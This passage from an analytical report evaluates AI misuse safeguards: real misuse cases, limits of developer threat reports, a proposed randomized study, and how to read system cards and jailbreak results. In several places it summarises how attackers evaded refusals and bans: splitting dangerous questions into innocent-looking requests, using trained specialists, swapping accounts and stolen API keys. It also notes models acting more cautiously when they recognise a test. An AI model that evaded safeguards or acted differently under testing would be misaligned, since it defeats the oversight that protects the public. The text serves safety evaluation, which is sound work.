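Livelsberger also had other means. Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technologies at Arizona State University, saw nothing in the exchange that wasn't available elsewhere, and a special forces soldier presumably needed less help than most people. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought some of the answers were exactly what a model should refuse to give. Both may be right, since ChatGPT could have refused more of the questions and Livelsberger could then have looked up the answers with a search engine.

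Many questions like his look innocent on their own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters with a set of harmful biology questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked directly, but an attacker who spread the work across many harmless-looking requests got about half right. Judging each request separately therefore misses a lot of misuse. Monitoring a user's whole history looked more promising, but the developer has to know which requests come from the same person.

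Checking for an effect is hard even after a developer has identified someone as dangerous. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after human review. OpenAI didn't tell the police because the reviewers didn't see a credible and imminent plan. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (CP24, 2026). OpenAI then learned the attacker's name from the news and found a second account. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) acknowledged that the company's system for catching returning users had missed that account.

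OpenAI banned the attacker's account eight months before the shooting, but the attacker still used ChatGPT through a second account. O'Leary writes that under its revised rules the company would now refer the first account to the police. No one can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, and O'Leary doesn't describe what the attacker did with the second account.

Safeguards also cover some weapons much better than others. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes a test in which the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. Knives are far easier for a lone attacker to get than bombs, though using one also requires much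 less advice.

DW also reports that many more attackers used AI in their planning in 2025. This doesn't show that safeguards got worse, because as more people use chatbots, more attackers will use them, even if they get no useful help. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks that involve AI but doubts that AI will make them more successful.

### Organised groups

The best evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in 57 sessions. They said that both main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for help with weapons, tactics and planning, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Each faction had a specialist unit that put commanders' questions to the models. ASIS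 International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that these units had five to 20 people and that Islamic State operatives supplied training, laptops and paid subscriptions.

The models sometimes refused requests about explosives and attacks, but the former members described the refusals as manageable. Trained users got around them, asked their trainers for help, or switched accounts when a company blocked one. The safeguards therefore blocked some requests and accounts without stopping the group. They may have made misuse harder by forcing the factions to rely on trained specialists. But the trainers also taught ordinary use of the models, so the safeguards were not the only reason the factions needed them.

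Boko Haram had many ways to carry out attacks without AI. Its insurgency began long before chatbots existed, and the conflict has killed about 43,000 people. Former members credited AI with stronger explosives and better use of small units. But Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and doesn't claim that AI enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. Former fighters may also find it hard to tell whether the group learned something from a model or by fighting.

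The evidence is rather old. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, but Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. ASIS International reports that the AI use described in the interviews was mainly in 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since then. Juelich didn't test whether the same methods would still work.

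Criminals can avoid the identity checks made when an account is opened by taking over an honest customer's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes hackers suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One attacker stole an API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to an AI company, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic eventually disrupted the activity, but three weeks is a long time for attackers who, in another case, went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

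### State-backed groups

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers got past Claude's refusals at the start, but their sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets.

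The monitoring may have saved some of the other targets, but nobody knows how many the group would have breached. The group had its own staff and mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, so without it the staff would have had much more to do, but they could still have hacked. Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude, so it couldn't tell whether they continued with another model. Replacing Claude would be easier now because better open-weight models are available.

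Banning accounts has a similar limit when AI is only one part of a propaganda campaign. OpenAI's February threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users had ChatGPT write and translate social media posts and edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. Their most ambitious African project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, though OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground. The bans removed access to ChatGPT but left Rybar's channels and followers in place. Those probably mattered more, since OpenAI found that the popularity of the posting accounts likely did more to attract attention than the use of AI. The network had also published some of the posts before the bans.

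In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that the company had banned another cluster of Russian accounts for promoting a supposed community of experts. Repeated bans might mean that OpenAI is finding operations quickly or that new ones keep replacing the old, and we can't tell which from the number of bans.

### Do offenders switch models?

Timm and colleagues found that the cost of beating safeguards varies more than a hundredfold between companies, so attackers have a good reason to try another model after a refusal. However, documented cases of attackers doing so are hard to find.

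The closest case involves a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's February report, the user asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators then found matching hashtags and cartoons online, none of which appeared to come from its models.

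The refusal worked as intended, but the campaign apparently went ahead anyway. The wider Chinese effort had hundreds of staff and ran open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers. The staff could plausibly have switched to one of these models to write the plan, but they could also have written it themselves. OpenAI learned what happened only because the user came back and told ChatGPT about it.

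The campaign did little damage. None of the videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and most of the posts got no response. Perhaps ChatGPT would have planned a better campaign, in which case the refusal did some good. But the report also claimed that social media companies had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so the companies may deserve more of the credit.

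Other evidence shows that offenders use several models, but not why. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video generators. Someone who uses one model for text and another for video hasn't necessarily switched because of a safeguard. Former Boko Haram members did give refusals as a reason, saying they combined tools to get the answers they wanted when one model refused. But they were describing a general habit, and their testimony doesn't include a record of a particular request moving from one company to another.

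We have good evidence that banned users come back to the same service and that refusals don't always stop a project. We have only weak evidence about how often people switch models, but switching could still be common, since a company normally can't see what its former users do elsewhere.

### What threat reports leave out

Developers' threat reports are the main public source on AI misuse, and they cover only the people the developers caught. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model in a year and the developer catches 100. The next year, only 600 people misuse it, but the developer catches 150 because its detection has improved. Its reports would show misuse rising by 50% when it fell by 40%.

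Even the more systematic reports have this problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. Guru, Moix and Klein think attackers are becoming more dangerous but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

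Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to classify. Long, busy operations probably leave more detail than a single afternoon's misuse, so we can't assume that the 832 accounts resemble all those Anthropic banned, let alone those it missed. Anthropic also selected the cases in its September report, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". These cases can show what attackers are able to do, but not how often they do it.

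The same report contains what looks like good news for the strongest safeguards. Apart from one case of someone illicitly copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The safeguards may well deserve credit, but there are other explanations:

- Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of the nine months that the report covers, and Mythos 5 only ever went to selected partners.
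- Attackers may have been getting what they needed from cheaper Claude models.
- Some may have misused Fable 5 without Anthropic noticing.

Anthropic could make the result more informative by publishing how many people used each model and how many accounts it investigated and banned. If Fable 5 had a tenth of the use, finding none of 500 cases on it would be hard to explain by chance, but finding none of only ten would be fairly likely.

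Developers could also estimate how much misuse they miss. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, catch another batch later, and see how many of the second batch have marks. For AI misuse, a developer could compare two separate ways of finding offenders:

**Estimated total = (number found by method A × number found by method B) / number found by both**

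Suppose automated monitoring finds 200 malicious accounts, and investigators working from victims' complaints find 50, including 10 that monitoring had already caught. The estimated total is 200 × 50 / 10, or 1,000 accounts, of which the two methods together have found 240. If careful offenders tend to escape both methods, the true total is higher. A rough estimate like this would be more useful than another dozen case studies.

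### Better evidence from drugs and cybercrime

Researchers in other fields have measured what happens after authorities make a crime harder to commit. Making methamphetamine requires chemicals called precursors, some of which are also ingredients in cold medicine. The US government has tried to control both the wholesale supply of these chemicals and the sale of the medicines in shops.

*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) studied what happened after the government shut down major suppliers of methamphetamine precursors in 1995. Methamphetamine became much more expensive and less pure, and fewer users ended up in hospital. But the price recovered within months, and purity and hospital admissions later moved back towards their old levels as producers found other supplies. If the study had covered only the first few weeks, the shutdown would have looked like a clear success.

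*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) examined later restrictions on cold medicine, which states introduced at different times, allowing the same kind of comparison as in the Lojack study. The number of small methamphetamine laboratories fell substantially, but the drug's price and purity barely changed. Larger producers, who didn't buy their ingredients from local pharmacies, could keep supplying the market.

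If these researchers had counted only closed laboratories, they would have concluded that the restrictions had greatly reduced the drug supply. What buyers paid and what they got for their money were more useful measures. Counting banned AI accounts has the same weakness as counting closed laboratories. AI researchers could record what criminals charge for jailbroken accounts and test whether those accounts still give useful answers. A price that jumps after a new safeguard and stays high would be good evidence that misuse has become harder. If it returns to normal within a month, the sellers have probably adapted.

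Stopping only the least capable offenders may, however, do more good against violence than it did against methamphetamine. Drug producers compete for the same customers, so a large laboratory can replace what a small one stops making, whereas a terrorist organisation doesn't carry out an extra attack because a chatbot has refused to help someone acting alone. Online fraud is closer to the drug market, because a large gang can contact the victims whom a small one no longer reaches.

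Police action against "booters" is a closer parallel. Booters are websites that, for a small fee, flood someone else's website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared the number of attacks before and after a series of police actions. It used measurements of the attacks and the booters' own usage figures, so its results didn't depend on how many people the police arrested.

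Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, and closing a single website reduced attacks only briefly. The reduction lasted longer after a coordinated operation in December 2018, in which the FBI closed several sites. Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning potential customers that these attacks were illegal. During the campaign, the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets continued to rise.

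When one company bans a user, the user can look for another, just as customers can when one booter is closed. Bans by several companies at once should work better, at least against people who can't run their own models. The advertisements suggest that warning casual users could help too. But booter customers were mostly buying a service they couldn't provide themselves, whereas a skilled team can download an open-weight model. Each booter attack also produces traffic that researchers can measure, while a model's help with a bombing or a fraud may leave no trace outside the chat log.

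### A study that developers could run

AI companies often introduce new safeguards gradually. If they randomized the order of the rollout, they could learn at little extra cost whether the safeguards worked. Suppose several companies want to test a stricter identity check for new accounts that resemble ones they have banned. They could introduce it in a randomly chosen half of the countries they serve and add the rest six months later. Before starting, they would publish the outcomes they planned to measure and the result that would count as failure.

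One outcome would be the share of banned users who return to the same company within 90 days. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with the new check | 30% | 14% |
| Countries still waiting for it | 30% | 26% |

Returns fell by 16 percentage points where the check was introduced, but they also fell by 4 points where nothing had changed, so the better estimate of the check's effect is 12 points. If users banned in the first group of countries also became 5 points more likely to turn up at another participating company, the reduction is only 7 points. Some banned users will also have moved to open-weight models, where none of the companies can see them, so 7 points is the most the check could have achieved.

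To measure those moves, the companies would need to compare their users without handing over customer lists. Each could use the same secret key to turn phone numbers and payment details into scrambled codes, then send them to an independent body that counts matches. The count would miss criminals who use a new phone number and a stolen card, so the study would underestimate switching, especially among skilled offenders. One account may also represent several people, since DW reports that supporters of extremist groups split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

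Offenders could also hide where they are connecting from, as OpenAI has described users in China doing, to appear to be in a country that doesn't have the check yet. The researchers should look for a sudden rise in suspicious accounts in those countries. If they ignored it, the check would seem to work better than it does, because some of the people it turned away would be raising the figures in the comparison group.

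The study could give clear answers only for common kinds of misuse. With about 170 banned users in each group, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 26% and 14%, if each user's behaviour were independent. In practice it would need more users, because people in the same country have a lot in common. Large companies probably ban enough scammers for this, but no company bans enough skilled bomb-makers. A developer also shouldn't delay a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons in half the world just to get a cleaner comparison.

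Results for scammers may not apply to other attackers, so the developers should report each tier separately. They could classify users by their behavior before their first ban, including how long they persisted and how much skill they showed. For casual users, the main question is whether they ever try again. For persistent novices and skilled teams, the main questions are how long they take to resume their misuse and how much they pay for access.

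There will always be few cases involving terrorist organisations and states, so investigators would have to study each one in more detail. The evidence is scattered among companies that see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies that have classified reports, and researchers who talk to former members. According to the Washington Examiner, Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where officials with security clearance and company representatives could combine this evidence. Such a centre could check whether a group that lost its accounts at one company had appeared at another, which no company can do alone.

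Police and researchers could also start looking now for direct evidence that offenders switch apps after a refusal. A seized phone might show a refusal in one app and the same question in another five minutes later. Researchers could ask former offenders what they did the first time a model refused to help, and whether they ever gave up. People who gave up before committing any crime will be the hardest to find, even though the safeguard worked best on them.

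## Reading a developer's report on its safeguards

When a company releases a leading AI model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards apply to it. For most outsiders, the card is the main evidence on whether the safeguards work. The company writes the card, so it chooses which tests to report and which details to leave out.

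A reader should first check which product a result describes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the latest versions of Fable and Mythos, which are still the same model with different safeguards. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. A high score on a dangerous task would therefore be a warning sign for Fable but expected for Mythos. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that it had labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Because developers revise system cards after release, anyone who quotes one should give the date of the version they used.

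### What the common claims support

The table lists some claims about recent models, taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own publications, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio is an independent organisation that tests how much AI models could help with biological misuse.

| Model | Claim | Tester | What to ask next |
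|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models | OpenAI | Ten times what, and how much of it was harmless? |
| GPT-6 Astra | Refuses 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Did a few jailbreaks cause most of the failures? |
| Fable 5 | New filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Does it block similar techniques? |
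| Fable 5.1 | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Anthropic | How hard did anyone look, and what else did they find? |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Refuses every request for help evading the screening of DNA orders | SecureBio | What happens if one layer fails? |

A refusal rate is most useful for comparing models on the same test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, but this doesn't show how either model would do against other attacks.

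An outside test can give a different impression of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's requests, yet FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on it in July and found no universal jailbreak. Both results can be right. FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, so many attacks could have worked on a third of the requests without being counted. OpenAI also presents its figure as evidence that the model itself has become better at refusing, but an ordinary user's request must also get past separate classifiers. OpenAI may have used stronger attacks as well, since it searches for weaknesses in its own systems, while FAR.AI relied largely on public techniques.

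With a weaker model, the developer's figure can look good even when outside testers get a bad result. FAR.AI found that 63 of 1,000 random attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks. A developer that tested only ten such attacks would have had a 52% chance of missing every universal one (0.937^10). It could then accurately report a low rate of harmful answers for a model that FAR.AI's toolkit could break for about $58. Testing with plain harmful requests, or with jailbreaks the model had already learned to refuse, would lower the rate further.

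Readers can't judge a relative improvement without knowing the baseline. If earlier safeguards caught 5% of harmful requests, catching ten times as many would still let half of them through. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". It drew its test prompts from real traffic and human red-teaming, which is a good way to choose them, but a reader still needs the failure rates of both models being compared to judge the size of the improvement. Some of the extra requests that stronger safeguards block may also be harmless. OpenAI acknowledges that the GPT-5.6 safeguards can interfere with harmless work, and it lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

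A test on attacks that the developer didn't train on is more informative than a block rate for one known technique. For its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic sorted about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is good evidence that the new classifier worked beyond the exact prompts in its training data, although the same people may have written prompts in both halves. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

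The more thoroughly testers searched for severe jailbreaks, the more reassuring it is that they found none. OpenAI warns in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. The warning is about tests of whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies just as well to misuse safeguards.

The result also depends on what the company counts. If "critical" means the top level of Anthropic's draft severity scale, testers could have found several jailbreaks one level down and the claim about Fable 5.1 would still be true. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A company that reports in its card how many jailbreaks testers found should therefore define "jailbreak"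 and state how many claims it rejected.

Praise from an outside body is weaker evidence than it looks if it comes without numbers. CAISI reportedly agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which suggests that experts examined them and weren't alarmed, but a reader can't tell from this what they attacked or for how long. Outside praise or testing may also concern something other than the misuse safeguards, in which case it isn't evidence about whether they would stop an attacker. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 cites agreement from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but on the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. The contents of the GPT-6 Astra card list the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside testers of the model's alignment.

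### Results with and without safeguards

A model can do badly on a dangerous task because it doesn't know how, or because it refuses. The difference matters to anyone who finds a way past the refusals. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore makes the case that developers should report both what a model can do without its safeguards and how well the safeguards hold up under attack. The researchers illustrated this with four models that are now old. They measured chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough to avoid refusals, then turned the questions into dangerous requests:

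| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would think GPT-4o and o1 were equally dangerous. Refusals alone would put o1 in the same group as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a jailbroken or stolen o1 would provide much more chemistry knowledge. At the time, Anthropic published results only for versions of its models that refused less, and Google only for Gemini with its safeguards on, so readers couldn't use the companies' own reports to compare the models on both knowledge and refusals.

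SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows why outside testers need access to a model both with and without its safeguards. On October 26, 2026, about three weeks before release, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several versions of the model. One had all its production safeguards, one had the biology classifiers switched off, and an unreleased one had no biological safeguards. The unreleased version scored 69.8% on a test of evading DNA screening, so the model had a dangerous ability that safeguards needed to block.

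The version with production safeguards refused every request on that test. With the classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1%, although earlier models had refused 100% under the same conditions. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and then helped, and SecureBio points out that such help could still apply to the dangerous one. After SecureBio reported this on October 30, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

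If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have recorded 100% both before and after the fix. The product would still have depended on a single layer, and anyone who got past the classifiers, or had permission to use the model without them, would have met almost no resistance. This is good evidence for testing layers separately as well as together. The updated model may still answer similar requests outside SecureBio's test, since a developer can improve a benchmark result without fixing the wider problem.

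Readers also need to check how refusals affect a score. SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test, far above the experts' 21.6%, but SecureBio excluded the questions the model refused. The score therefore measures the model's ability and is weak evidence of how much help an ordinary user would get.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 reports that jailbreak resistance got worse and that the company adjusted what the models would refuse. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but thinks the adjustment only partly fixed the problem. A new model may have weaker refusals than the one it replaces, so results for the old model don't carry over. The card also describes more signs that Astra recognises when someone is testing it. If a model behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test, its refusal rate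 could be better there than in ordinary use.

Publishing both sets of results can also show how safeguards hinder honest users. In September, Anthropic published Fable 5.1's and Mythos 5.1's scores in one table. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards had interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking.

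According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model, a weaker model that takes over when the safeguards are triggered. An attacker who breaks the fallback doesn't get Fable's full abilities, so these successes may matter less. But a report that covered only the main model would have left them all out.

### Five steps, applied to one report

The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers evaluate safeguards in five steps:

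1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they should stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop harmful use of the system, some keep attackers from getting access to it, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting it or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, and improve the tests as better methods appear.
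5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and show the reasoning to outsiders, with redactions if necessary.

Anthropic's May 2025 report is good to practise on because it contains a full argument as well as test results. Anthropic had promised to make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. It had in mind attackers with a basic scientific or technical background who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

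Anthropic said that nobody could yet put a reliable number on the risk, so it didn't promise to keep the risk below any particular level. A reader can check whether the obstacles exist but can't use the report to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic did use a fixed baseline, counting only harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023, so it couldn't excuse a dangerous model by saying that a rival's was just as dangerous.

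The safeguards included classifiers, a vetting process for customers who needed a version without them, and contractors who watched black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access codes. This was the main evidence that the classifiers worked:

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public challenge with eight chemical weapons questions | Four people got all eight answers, after at least 33 hours each | Used larger classifiers that could block more harmless requests |
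| Known jailbreaks applied to 25 harmful biology questions | Blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts | Few questions, and no new kinds of attack |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bounty programme | Blocked 98.3%, against 93.1% for an earlier system | The attackers had been trying to beat a different version |
| Two published sets of biology questions | Blocked 64.6% and 72.3% | Neither set contains the most dangerous questions |

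The 99.7% block rate doesn't rule out a jailbreak that works on every question. Blocking 99.7% of 10,000 prompts lets about 30 through. If each jailbreak was tried once with each of the 25 questions, a jailbreak that always worked would account for 25 of those 30. The 30 could also have come from 30 different jailbreaks that each worked once. Anthropic could have settled this by publishing the success rate of the best jailbreak.

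The public challenge is stronger evidence because people could adapt their attacks. Even those who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so the classifiers kept slowing them down after they had found a method that worked. Participants also had an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, to tell them how good their answers were. Everyone who solved the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. But the deployed classifiers were smaller than the ones in the challenge, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be easier to beat.

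Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on how quickly it could respond to a new jailbreak. It could train a new classifier in under an hour and test it in another hour or two, although deploying it might take days. Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At the upper end of that range, such a jailbreak would be available 73 days a year.

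That may be too often even for the attackers in Anthropic's own argument. Someone who works on a weapon for two months could save up questions and ask them on the six to twelve days when a jailbreak works. They would have to wait for advice when something went wrong, and they would have to notice each new jailbreak before Anthropic blocked it, but a few days are enough to ask dozens of questions. Anthropic could at least test the prediction by publishing how many days such a jailbreak was available.

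The company was open about several other gaps. Its safeguards gave less protection against people who needed only a little help, or who chose a kind of weapon it hadn't focused on. It also relied partly on jailbreaks making the model less capable, and its own researchers have since advised against this. It didn't publish the details of its threat models or its account of how the safeguards work when other companies host its models. It promised to reassess the whole argument at least once a year and to act within 30 days of learning of a change that seriously weakened it.

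When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of the harms its cyber classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. The activities it lists as harmless include fixing software flaws, studying malware and responding to attacks, according to IT Brief New Zealand. An outsider can use such a list to tell whether an answer from the model is a failure of the safeguard or something Anthropic decided to allow.

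In August, Anthropic announced that, after an update, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. This clearly helps doctors and students, but to judge the safeguard, a reader would also want to know whether harmful questions now get through more often. Anthropic has also expanded the programmes that let outside organisations use Mythos, so reports should state how many organisations have access and how often the company has had to withdraw it.

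### Who checks, and who can redact

Outside testers traditionally saw only what a developer chose to send them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

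In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Access like this should help with a system card's biggest weakness, that the company selects what goes into it. Someone inside can ask about the tests that went badly. But an evaluator who depends on a company for access may hesitate to embarrass it, even if the company has no veto. The agreed scope matters too, because an assessor can do excellent independent work on a different risk. For example, the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) list a METR report in Anthropic's latest card, but that report is about the model's capabilities.

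Timing affects how useful an outside report is. SecureBio gave OpenAI its final report on November 13, four days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and published a summary on December 2. This let OpenAI fix what the report found before release, which matters most, but customers used the model for two weeks before they could read the findings. A short delay in publishing is reasonable if a jailbreak still works. But a report published after the model it describes has been replaced does little to help anyone decide whether to trust the product.

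OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes them as part of how the company decides whether a model can move from research to use by its own staff and then to release. Writing down the argument should make weak assumptions easier to spot. It will do more good if outsiders can read the argument and object to it.

### What developers need to keep secret

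Developers argue that publishing details of their safeguards would help attackers. This is clearly true of working jailbreaks, the exact questions in a weapons test, and the patterns that trigger an investigation. But developers also withhold details for other reasons. Anthropic redacted parts of its 2025 report because some material could help attackers, some was commercially sensitive, and some was preliminary. Only the first reason is about safety, and readers can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction unless the company says so.

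Most of the facts an outsider needs to judge a safeguard would be of little use to an attacker, because they don't reveal how to get past it. A developer can publish how many people tested the safeguard, how skilled they were, how long they spent and how often they succeeded. It can also report how many harmless requests the safeguard blocks and how long it took to fix each serious jailbreak.

If a safeguard is much quicker to beat in one area than in another, publishing the time for each area shows attackers where to start, but keeping the shorter time secret forever would mislead everyone else. The developer could show the shorter time to outside assessors immediately, fix the weakness, and then publish the old figure with its date.

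### Questions to take to a system card

1. Which model does the result describe, with which safeguards switched on, and on what date?
2. Whom does the developer want to stop, and what skills, money and time does it assume they have?
3. How much could those people do with the best model they can download for free?
4. What can the model do with its safeguards off?
5. What did the testers count as a successful attack, and as a universal jailbreak?
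6. How well did the single best attack work, as well as the average one?
7. Who did the testing, how long did the most persistent person spend, and could they change their approach after a refusal?
8. Did they face the whole product, including account bans and any fallback model, and did anyone also test the layers separately?
9. How many harmless requests does the safeguard block?
10. How quickly has the developer fixed earlier jailbreaks, and when will it test again?
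11. What did the company remove from its own report or an outsider's, and did it give a reason for each removal?
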